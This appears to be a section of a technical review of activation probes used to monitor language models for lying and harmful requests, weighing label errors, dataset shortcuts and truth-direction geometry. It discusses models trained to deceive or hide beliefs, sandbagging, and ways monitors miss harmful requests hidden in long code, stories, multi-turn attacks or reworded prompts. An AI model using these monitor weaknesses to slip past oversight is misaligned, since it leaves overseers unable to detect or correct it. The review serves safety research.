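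The good results within DolusChat depend mostly on lies the model had been told to tell. The full paper, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), also reports results for lies told without an added instruction. At the threshold used in training, the probe flagged only 9% of these in an 8B model and 2% in a 70B model. According to the paper, this isn't strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle.

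### When the label may be wrong

A probe's output may be correct even when it differs from the label. Smith and colleagues describe three ways researchers can label a response as deceptive when the model isn't deceiving anyone in the sense that matters for safety.

- *Reflexes.* Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. It may do so automatically, without trying to make Alice believe anything, much as an opossum plays dead when threatened.
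- *Role-play.* In one test of honesty, the model guards a secret facility and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in character, with descriptions of its posture and steady voice, as if it was writing a story. The insider-trading test has the same weakness, since it gives the model the role of a trading bot called Alpha.
- *Changed beliefs.* When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to make it drop the claim. They think the prompt may really have changed what the model believed, in which case its answer was honest.

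Labels of this kind are also hard to apply consistently. Hopkins and colleagues asked each question neutrally, then again under pressure, and treated a contradiction between the answers as a possible lie. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases, about 25% of the labels changed. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of examples, depending on the category, but each category had at most ten examples.

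We can estimate how much wrong labels would lower a score. Suppose that a share q of the supposed lies are really honest, and a share r of the supposedly honest answers are really lies. Take a perfect lie detector that treats mislabelled answers like any others of their true kind. If one answer in a pair has the wrong label, the detector has an even chance of ranking the pair as the labels require. If both are wrong, it always appears to fail. Its AUROC is therefore

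(1 − q)(1 − r) + ½[q(1 − r) + r(1 − q)] = 1 − (q + r)/2.

With equal numbers of lies and honest answers, (q + r)/2 is the share of labels that are wrong. If 25% to 30% of the labels were wrong, a perfect detector would score 0.70 to 0.75, the same range the fine-tuned detectors scored on new kinds of lie. But those detectors scored 0.95 on the kinds they were trained on, which were labeled by the same process. Wrong labels can explain both results only if the mistakes follow patterns that a detector can learn for one kind of lie but that don't apply to another.

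The formula also shows that wrong labels can't easily explain scores below 0.5, because more than half the labels would have to be wrong. A score such as 0.374 more likely means the probe follows a cue that reverses on the new data, or the researchers' definition of lying differs systematically from what the probe measures. Von Klinski and colleagues, for instance, count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, even when it fits the character's beliefs. Someone who wanted to detect answers that fit the character would reverse the labels, which would change the "Did you lie?" probe's score from 0.328 to 0.672.

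Researchers can reduce the problem by checking what a model believes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers the same way in all ten neutral attempts, then gives the model a hint that changes its answer. This excludes questions on which the model was guessing, but the hint might still have changed its belief.

Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models trained to deceive, and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. One earlier model, trained to secretly believe that the user was female, assumed the user was male in 23% of cases. They therefore trained new models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief, and checked whether the belief affected unrelated tasks, such as translating a sentence into a language with gendered verbs. The newer of the two base models acted on its hidden belief about gender in 78%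 of these cases.

This method has its own bias. Researchers must show that a model secretly believes something other than what it says, so they can only include lies that some method can detect. Even so, the Goldowsky-Dill probe did badly on these models, which suggests that wrong labels aren't the whole explanation. It also did badly when Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model the same secret about gender in a prompt, so the effects of fine-tuning can't be the only reason for its poor results on this secret.

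### What each view of features would have expected

If models compute a single variable for deception, probes trained on one kind of lie should work on others. The results from the original 70B model fit this prediction, but most later results don't. A realist can reply that the failed probes detected a mixture of deception and other cues, and the new probe from von Klinski and colleagues supports this to some extent. Making two cues unreliable in the training data produced a direction that worked for fifteen characters the probe had never seen. But that probe learned to separate true statements from false ones, so its success is evidence for a truth variable in three open-weight models, not for a variable that represents the intent to deceive.

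The real-patterns view allows for several patterns of deception, which fits the finding that different prompts worked best on different datasets.

Hopkins and colleagues found that detectors work on lies that look like the training examples, as an instrumentalist who relies on resemblance would have expected. The original result is harder to explain by resemblance, because incomplete facts about whales look nothing like a conversation about insider trading. A possible explanation is that both involve a prompt that gives the model a role to play.

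A realist could also have expected some of the failures. Smith and colleagues think that models probably use separate mechanisms for different reflexive lies, not a single variable. If so, a probe that had found a variable for strategic deception should not flag a model that automatically gives Alice wrong answers, and a low score on such a test would not be evidence against the probe.

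## How well do harmful-intent probes hold up on new data?

A harmful-intent probe uses a model's activations to estimate whether a user is asking for something dangerous. Harmful requests are easier to label than deception because a person can usually judge a request from its text, without knowing what the model believes. Researchers have therefore tested these probes on many datasets, but the results seem to conflict. Some probes miss nearly every harmful request in a new dataset, while others almost always rank new harmful requests above harmless ones.

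### Accurate probes that miss new requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined ordinary prompts with a dataset of harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets.

They then tested probes on three datasets not used in training. On Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, accuracy was 79% to 95%. On HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests, it fell to 0% to 43%. One probe for Gemma-3-27B detected none of the HarmBench requests.

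Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned surface cues, and compared them with naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the classifiers were usually more than 95% accurate, and never less than 84%. Since counting words works nearly as well as a probe on these datasets, they are too easy to show whether the probes also rely on words.

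In the next, more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones in the same form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten requests correctly and flagged the other 63% to 92% as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to change their form, accuracy on two of the datasets rose to between 83% and 100%.

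Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the phrasing of instructions rather than harmfulness. Their experiment shows that the probes flag harmless text phrased like their harmful training data, but the test was unusually hard because the rewritten requests were close copies of prompts labelled harmful in training. Wang and colleagues also told GPT-4o to use similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", which a model might process as a misspelling of the original. The paraphrasing changed only harmless requests. If harmful requests paraphrased in the same way also stopped triggering the probes, that would be better evidence that the probes had learned only phrasing.

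Finally, Wang and colleagues tested the probes on the harmless half of XSTest, a collection of prompts in which alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe requests. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these harmless prompts, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

Training on such contrasts helps but doesn't remove the problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on XSTest itself. On types of prompt left out of training, their AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that saw only the text, so the probes were using more than alarming words. Yet on a different benchmark, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

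The models seem to have the information that the probes miss. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether requests were safe, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench and almost all of the ordinary instructions. However, a system that only detected alarming words might also do well on these four datasets, so the rewritten requests or XSTest would have been a better test of whether the models understand harm.

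### Low accuracy with the ranking intact

The steepest falls that Wang and colleagues found are in accuracy at a fixed threshold, on datasets where every request is harmful. Accuracy on such a dataset is the same as recall, so a shift in scores can reduce it to zero without changing the AUROC. Here are some invented scores, with a threshold of 0.5:

| | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of harmful requests | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 |
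| Scores of harmless requests | 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 |
| Accuracy on harmful requests | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy on harmless requests | 100% | 100% |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Moving the threshold to 0.25 would fix every mistake on the new data, but a user would need some labelled examples to know this.

The published accuracies put limits on how well the probes could have ranked the new requests. Let r be the share of harmful requests that a probe flags, and f the share of harmless ones. Every flagged harmless request scores above every unflagged harmful one, so at least f(1 − r) of the pairs are in the wrong order. Similarly, at least r(1 − f) are in the right order. Therefore

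r(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − r).

The Gemma probe that caught nothing in HarmBench flagged 10.2% of Dolly, so its AUROC on the two datasets together could be from 0 to 0.898. For a Llama-3.1-8B probe that caught 41.7% of AdvBench and flagged 14% of Dolly, the range is 0.36 to 0.92. These rates are compatible with the probes ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones fairly well or very badly.

A uniform drop in scores can't be the whole explanation, though, because it would have reduced false alarms. Instead, the probes flagged 5% to 21% of Dolly after making almost no mistakes on familiar data. Six of the seven probes trained on one of the harmful sets flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. So the ranking probably got worse too, but the accuracies don't show by how much.

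Other work shows that probes can still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones on new data. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted directions using only 100 requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions. The test data included more prompts from these sources, along with harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from XSTest. Across twelve small models, the average AUROC was 0.982, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 80%. Llorente-Saguer also removed a difference in punctuation that would have let a classifier separate AdvBench requests from the ordinary instructions almost perfectly, since the former always end with a full stop and the latter usually don't.

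A probe that ranks prompts well may still not be a usable detector. When Llorente-Saguer applied a direction from the base version of Gemma-3 to the instruction-tuned version, the AUROC was 0.922, compared with 0.979 for a direction fitted on the instruction-tuned version itself. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall was 17.5% for the transferred direction and 75.1% for the fitted one. A few harmless prompts with very high scores hardly affect the AUROC, but to avoid flagging them, the user has to set a threshold that most harmful requests don't reach.

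### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured transfer across a much larger collection of 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. The prompts include direct requests for harmful help, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or in the output of software tools. Fomin trained a probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

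The probes' AUROC was at least 0.996 for all four models on ordinary random splits, but fell to between 0.829 and 0.920 when whole datasets were held out, a drop of 0.08 to 0.165. Results for single datasets varied even more. On one set of attacks hidden in tool output, a probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 99%, while a probe for the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none.

Part of this drop may also come from combining scores that are on different scales. Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets before calculating the AUROC, but each dataset's scores came from a different probe. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the combined ranking gets worse even if each probe ranks requests well. The scales did differ, since the best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. But within individual datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts, the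 AUROC still ranged from 0.994 down to 0.655. The lowest AUROC was for instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, and changing the threshold would not raise it.

The probes might have learned to recognise datasets, which would make them fail on new data. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so knowing which dataset a prompt came from often reveals its label. A classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations 89% of the time.

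Fomin tested this explanation using features from a sparse autoencoder. He counted a feature as a shortcut if its weight in the classifier fell by more than half when some dataset was left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts. Removing all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap, and suggests that other features compensated for the missing ones.

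Removing information about the source more thoroughly didn't help either. Fomin deleted the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, and accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy on individual datasets changed much more, rising 21 points on one set of email attacks and falling 34 on the attacks in tool output. Information about a prompt's source and information about harm therefore seem to overlap in the activations, which is unsurprising because a dataset of password-extraction attempts differs from a dataset of bomb-making questions in both style and kind of harm.

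### Asking the model to classify the request

If models can recognise harmful requests when asked, asking might also make the answer easier for a probe to read. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message and read the activation at the end of that instruction. One version told the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. Others offered the labels "A" and "B" without saying what they meant, asked the model to read the message carefully, or stated an irrelevant fact about the ocean. They again tested the probes on datasets left out of training.

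The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points, compared with no added text:

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels improved the ranking about as much as the real ones. Qwen's probes had less room to improve because they already scored about 0.94 on average without any added text.

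The meaningful labels did matter for recall at a 1% false-positive rate. On Llama, they raised it by about 20 percentage points on average, while the meaningless labels "A" and "B" lowered it by 8. For HarmBench requests, for example, the meaningless labels raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.90 but cut recall from 24% to under 5%, while the meaningful labels raised the AUROC to 0.91 and recall to 45%. David and Fomin treat the exact size of these changes in recall with caution, because performance at a single strict threshold is noisy.

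In Gemma, adding an instruction to classify also made the activation differences between malicious and harmless prompts more similar across sources of attacks. Each source has a direction that runs from the average harmless activation to the average malicious one. Without added text, the directions for different sources were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.18. With the instruction, the average cosine rose to 0.90. A direction calculated from all the sources but one then separated the remaining source's attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.93, up from 0.74 without it.

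This is awkward for a realist who thinks a probe finds a variable the model was already using. David and Fomin add the instruction to a temporary copy of the model's stored computation and discard the copy after reading it, so the reply to the user does not change. If the common direction forms only in the copy, it plays no part in producing the reply. By Harding's criteria, the model might then represent harm when its task is to classify requests, but not when its task is to answer them.

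However, a realist could argue that the variable exists even without the added text, which only makes it readable at the token where the probe is applied. Two results support this. In Llama and Qwen, a direction calculated from the other sources already had an AUROC of 0.93 or more without any added text. In Gemma, any of the added texts raised this figure to about 0.93, so aligning the directions didn't require a request to classify. It might have been enough to read every prompt at the same final token instead of at whatever word the user ended with.

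Alignment also can't fully explain why the probes improved, because Llama's directions already transferred well, yet it had the largest gain. David and Fomin leave open whether an instruction to classify makes every property of the input easier for a probe to detect, or draws specifically on what safety training taught the model about harm. They suggest testing the same instruction with a probe for something unrelated to safety. An instrumentalist could use the instruction without knowing which explanation is right, but would want to know whether it will keep working on other models.

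The direction can also depend on which tokens the researcher uses activations from. Llorente-Saguer compared two methods at the same layer of the same models. One used the last token's activation, and the other took the highest value that each coordinate reached at any token. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet each separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.91 on activations collected by the other method. Llorente-Saguer concludes that probing finds a direction specific to the method "rather than a unique computational feature". A realist might object that the second method combines coordinates from different tokens into a vector that the network never computes, so there was little reason to expect the directions to match.

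### Long prompts and real conversations

A deployed probe has to find harmful requests in much longer and messier text than most benchmarks contain. Kramár and colleagues trained probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on short prompts and tested them on cyberattack requests placed before, after or between large collections of computer code. They compared several ways of combining the scores of single tokens:

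| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The plain average fails because it dilutes the evidence. A harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up about 1/9,000 of the average. An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, but enough irrelevant tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones.

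Kramár and colleagues trained the first two probes the same way and changed only how they combined the scores. The second probe caught almost all the long attacks, so a linear direction must still have responded to the harmful tokens. The first probe's 99% failure rate is therefore weak evidence about whether the model represents harm in long prompts.

Taking the highest score creates a different problem, because a longer prompt has more chances to cross the threshold by accident. If each ten-token window has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a prompt with ten separate windows has a 0.001% chance, while one with 90,000 has a chance of 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9%. The last probe in the table, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, keeps this risk fairly low.

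Even with better ways of combining scores, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks that became harmful only over several turns, although its training data included attacks of this kind. It also missed 42% of requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had hidden in a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% when prompted to judge the same stories.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, studied a concept broader than harmful intent. An interaction is high-stakes if the model's answer could have serious consequences, so a question about medical treatment counts even if the user means no harm. They trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including doctors' notes and dialogues with patients. The average AUROC was above 0.91, but at a 1% false-positive rate the best probe's recall was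 43%, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a monitor. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and the researchers discarded ambiguous cases, so real traffic would probably be harder to classify.

They also searched by hand for prompts that fooled the probe. It flagged a prompt about someone who had collected a food delivery through the "emergency exit doors", but not after they deleted the word "emergency". It missed prompts in favour of "responsible money laundering". It also gave a request for help harassing people a lower score when a request for a holiday itinerary came first.

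A small amount of data from the setting where the probe will run can improve it considerably. When McKenzie and colleagues continued training their probes with only 32 labelled examples from the new datasets, average AUROC rose noticeably, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. This is useful when people can collect such examples, but it also means the original probes hadn't captured everything that counts as high-stakes in the new setting.

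### How many alarms would be true?

Harmful requests, like lies, may be so rare that most alarms are false. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, and r and f are again the recall and the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are true is

rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)].

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and the probe has a recall of 95%. Among a million requests, it catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The number of false alarms depends on the false-positive rate:

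| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |

Distribution shift can change a probe's false-positive rate even if the threshold stays the same. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probes for Llama-3.1-8B flagged 0.4% of Dolly but 17.4% of a collection of company emails. With the same recall and the same share of harmful requests, about 19% of alarms would be correct on text like Dolly, and about 0.5% on text like the emails. Raising the threshold would limit false alarms, but the probe would catch fewer harmful requests. With the 43% recall that McKenzie and colleagues measured at a 1% false-positive rate, only 4% of alarms would be correct.

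A common remedy is to have a language model review the requests the probe flags. Suppose the reviewer confirms 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Of the probe's 10,940 alarms at a 1% false-positive rate, it would confirm 855 true ones and about 100 false ones, so about 90% of the confirmed alarms would be true.

That calculation assumes that the reviewer is as accurate on the probe's false alarms as on ordinary requests. But the harmless requests that a probe wrongly flags often sound harmful, so the reviewer may wrongly flag them too. Kramár and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 14% of the probe's false alarms, only about 38% of the confirmed alarms would be for harmful requests.

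## When transfer fails, does that show there is no general feature?

Many deception probes fail on kinds of lies that were missing from their training data. The model may have no general feature for deception, or it may have one that the probe missed. Low transfer scores are consistent with both explanations. High scores can also be misleading, because a probe can succeed in many domains by adding up a separate direction for each.

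### How a probe can miss a general direction

Suppose a network's activations have only two dimensions. In one domain, true statements have the activation (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1). In a second domain, true statements have (1, −1) and false ones (−1, 1). A difference-of-means probe trained on the first domain has the direction (1, 1). In the second domain, it gives both true statements (1 − 1) and false ones (−1 + 1) a score of 0, so its AUROC is 0.5. A probe trained on the second domain also has an AUROC of 0.5 on the first. Yet in both domains, the direction (1, 0) gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1.

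Each probe failed to transfer only because it also used the second dimension, whose relation to truth reverses between the domains. Someone who saw only the transfer scores might wrongly conclude that this network has no general truth direction.

The same numbers also fit the explanation that there is no general feature. The network may compute one variable along (1, 1) for the first domain and another along (1, −1) for the second. In that case, (1, 0) is just the average of those two directions, constructed by the researcher. Both explanations fit every activation, so choosing between them requires knowing which directions the rest of the network uses.

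### The dispute over one truth direction or many

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported truth directions that worked across topics and sentence forms. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether wording alone could explain such transfer. A classifier that used only words and short phrases, trained on plain and negated statements about cities, was right 50% of the time on negated statements about Spanish translations, compared with 96% and 99% for the published probes. The classifier doesn't draw on facts about the world, so this comparison doesn't test whether the probes relied on the probability the model assigned to each statement.

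In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler attributed failures on negated sentences to the mixture described earlier of a general truth direction and a polarity direction that reverses under negation. If these directions have strengths g and p, a difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements gives true negated statements a score proportional to g² − p². If p is larger than g, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones.

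Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both directions across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. Probes trained on plain statements at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, as the formula would suggest. At layer 12, the layer Bürger's team had studied, each direction explained about 33%. In deeper layers, the general direction dominated, and probes trained on plain statements worked on negated ones. A researcher who looked only at an early layer would have wrongly concluded that the model had no general direction.

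Other failures remained in deeper layers. At layer 25, Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements about how many of five listed cities are in a given country. A probe trained on such statements scored 0.82, but one trained on statements about two listed cities scored 0.57. The truth of the five-city statements was therefore partly readable, but along a direction that training on the two-city statements hadn't found.

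One response to such failures is to train on more kinds of data. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on three types of task left out of training, including summarisation. Average accuracy was up to 77% for Mistral-7B and about 70% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, for which probes trained on a single dataset reached only 51% to 54%. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks. Probes trained on ten examples per dataset were nearly as accurate as those trained on 800, which suggests that the variety of the data matters more than the amount.

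In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion. They trained probes to detect whether a model's own answer was correct, using seven datasets that included trivia, biology and mathematics. When they trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, performance fell substantially for every task. A more flexible detector with 16 small neural networks did no better. They also built each task's probe as a weighted sum of the other six, using labels from the task itself to choose the weights, but even this did worse than a probe trained directly on the task.

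Yet a single probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the seven separate probes. Azizian and colleagues don't count this as evidence of a general direction, because adding up the separate probes worked about as well. They argue that if the probes had overlapped much, adding them would have caused interference. This argument isn't decisive, because adding probes can cancel what differs between tasks and keep what they have in common. In the two-dimensional example, adding (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives (2, 0), the general direction.

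The drop on left-out tasks is better evidence against a general feature, because a general direction should have worked there. But Azizian and colleagues trained on far fewer datasets than Liu and colleagues, and their test was probably harder. They used the model's own mistakes, while Liu and colleagues mostly used false answers from multiple-choice questions or written by GPT models. A model that makes a mistake out of ignorance may have no internal sign that its answer is wrong.

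### Ten datasets and one joint probe

Ying and colleagues proposed the *truthfulness spectrum hypothesis* to try to reconcile these findings. Under this hypothesis, a model contains some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain may combine several of these directions.

Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B and the five kinds of truth described earlier (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). They added two kinds of lying:

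- *Sycophantic lying.* These are the cases mentioned earlier, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the honest examples, the user suggests the answer the model had already given when asked without any context. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement can't reveal the label.
- *Expectation-inverted lying.* The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expects false statements, and Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie.

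They also used three earlier deception datasets, covering role-play, insider trading and deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on both expectation-inverted and sycophantic lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

But one probe trained on all ten datasets did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that single-domain training doesn't find it.

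This joint probe can't be measuring literal truth, because it has to score "Paris is the capital of France" as honest after an ordinary prompt and as a lie after the prompt about a dishonest person. A perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUROC of 0 on the expectation-inverted data. Some people would also reject the label "lie" for a true statement in that data, since the model has disobeyed an instruction but hasn't misled anyone about the world.

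### Measuring how similar two probes are

Researchers often compare probes using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs of probes in Azizian and colleagues' study had a similarity below 0.5. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions for correct answers on three tasks, and no pair had a similarity above 0.31 in any of the five models.

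This measure treats every dimension as equally important, but a probe's scores depend only on dimensions in which the data vary. Ying and colleagues estimate that their activations effectively vary in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. They therefore use *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*, which weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv)).

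The directions u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) used earlier have an ordinary cosine of 0, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Suppose that on some test data the first dimension has variance 9, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Then uᵀΣv = 9 − 1 = 8, while uᵀΣu and vᵀΣv are both 9 + 1 = 10, so the weighted similarity is 8/10 = 0.8. The two probes give similar scores on these data because both scores depend mostly on the first dimension.

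In a linear fit across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity between a probe and one trained on the test domain accounted for 98% of the variation in the first probe's AUROC (R² = 0.98). Ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56%. It was near zero both for a pair that transferred almost perfectly (definitional to empirical truth, AUROC 0.99) and for a pair that transferred poorly (sycophancy to definitional truth, 0.60). Nearly perpendicular probe directions are therefore weak evidence that a model represents truth separately in each domain.

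The R² of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks. The weighted cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe whose scores closely match those of a successful probe will also succeed. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, proved why the relation is nearly a straight line. Let s be the gap between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the classes are the same size, the scores follow a bell curve and the best possible probe separates the classes very well, then

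AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and cos_Σ ≈ s / √(4 + s²),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both curves flatten as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line, with a slope near 1/√π, or 0.564:

| s | Weighted cosine | AUROC | 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

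The follow-up study found an R² above 0.93 in every condition, across three models and 24 datasets. Some of those datasets concern gender or the topic of a news story, so the relation is a general property of linear classifiers, not something specific to truth. The relation was weaker for difference-of-means probes, at 0.79. The calculation also needs labelled data from the test domain, and anyone with such data could test the probe directly. The measure can explain a failure of transfer, but it can't predict one in a domain without labels.

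### Erasing truth directions one at a time

To find directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues removed some directions and looked at what remained. Their first procedure, *Stratified INLP*, has two stages:

1. Train a probe on all domains together and scale its direction v to length 1. Replace each activation h with h − (h·v)v, which removes everything along v. Train another probe on the result, and repeat. This gives several general directions at right angles to one another.
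2. With the general directions removed, train probes on each domain separately, again removing each direction after finding it.

Between the stages, they also removed directions shared by only some of the domains. (The paper's text lists 14 removals before the second stage, while a figure caption lists 22.) The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical truth to 100% on insider trading. Later general directions also worked across domains, so there isn't a single general direction. The second-stage directions were accurate on their own domain but mostly near chance on the others.

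The second procedure uses *LEACE*, an erasure method that changes activations as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from detecting a chosen label. Ying and colleagues erased one kind of truth, retrained probes on the others and tested them on every domain. The new probes were still perfect on their own domains but failed completely on the erased one. On the remaining domains, some transferred well and others didn't. Before the erasure, all five kinds of truth had seemed to depend on the same direction. A model fitted to these results assigned most weight to directions shared by three to six domains.

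These experiments show that no single direction holds all the usable information about truth. But a surface cue in one dataset would also produce a direction that works only on that dataset. A language model wrote most of the true and false statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced such cues.

### What happened when researchers steered the model

If the domain-specific directions were only surface cues, changing them should not make the model more truthful. Ying and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

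log P(correct) − log P(wrong).

They then added a fixed multiple of one direction at layer 15 and measured the change. The average change was +0.05 for the 14 domain-specific directions and −0.07 for the general one. A correct answer that had been twice as probable as the wrong one would become about 2.10 times as probable with the domain-specific change and 1.86 times with the general one. The effects were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. The helpful directions mainly made the wrong answer less probable, while the general direction made both answers more probable, especially the wrong one.

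Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of domain-specific directions, and that only the domain-specific ones affect the model's output. The general direction would then be useful for monitoring but not for steering. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that directions for detecting deception can differ from directions for controlling it.

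But the steering result is weak evidence against a general feature. The effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, which resemble the training data for most of the domain-specific directions. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one, which was also trained partly on sycophancy. Different directions might do better in a test where the model could flatter a user.

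### How chat training changes the picture

A base model has learned only to predict text, and developers train it further to make a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four kinds of truth together, leaving out ethical truth, and tested them on sycophantic lying. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the AUROC was 0.74 in the base model but 0.62 in the chat model. The probe directions for sycophantic lying and for the other kinds of truth were also more similar in the base models. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only with a heavier penalty on large probe weights.

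The authors suggest that this change may help explain why chat models flatter users more, but they didn't test whether it causes the flattery. The change means that how widely a truth direction applies can depend on a model's training, so a failure of transfer in a chat model doesn't show that its base model had equally separate directions.

### Choosing dimensions that transfer

If probes fail because they use the wrong dimensions, removing those dimensions should help. Yoo and Skapars tried this with the role-play probe that had scored 0.606 on sandbagging and 0.706 on one of the insider-trading sets. They described the role-play activations using 100 *principal components*, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the data vary along them. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the score on the target data, but they always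 learned the probe's weights from the role-play data. With about 14 components, the scores rose to 0.832 and 0.929, close to those of probes trained on the target data.

These scores don't show how well a probe would transfer to an unknown domain, because labels from the target domain guided the choice of components. There are about 4 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 14 components from 100, so a search could easily find a set that suits one dataset. Yoo and Skapars tested each set on held-out target examples, so the chosen components can't have succeeded only by fitting noise. But they could still reflect a surface cue that the role-play and target data share. Yoo and Skapars call the result an upper bound on transfer.

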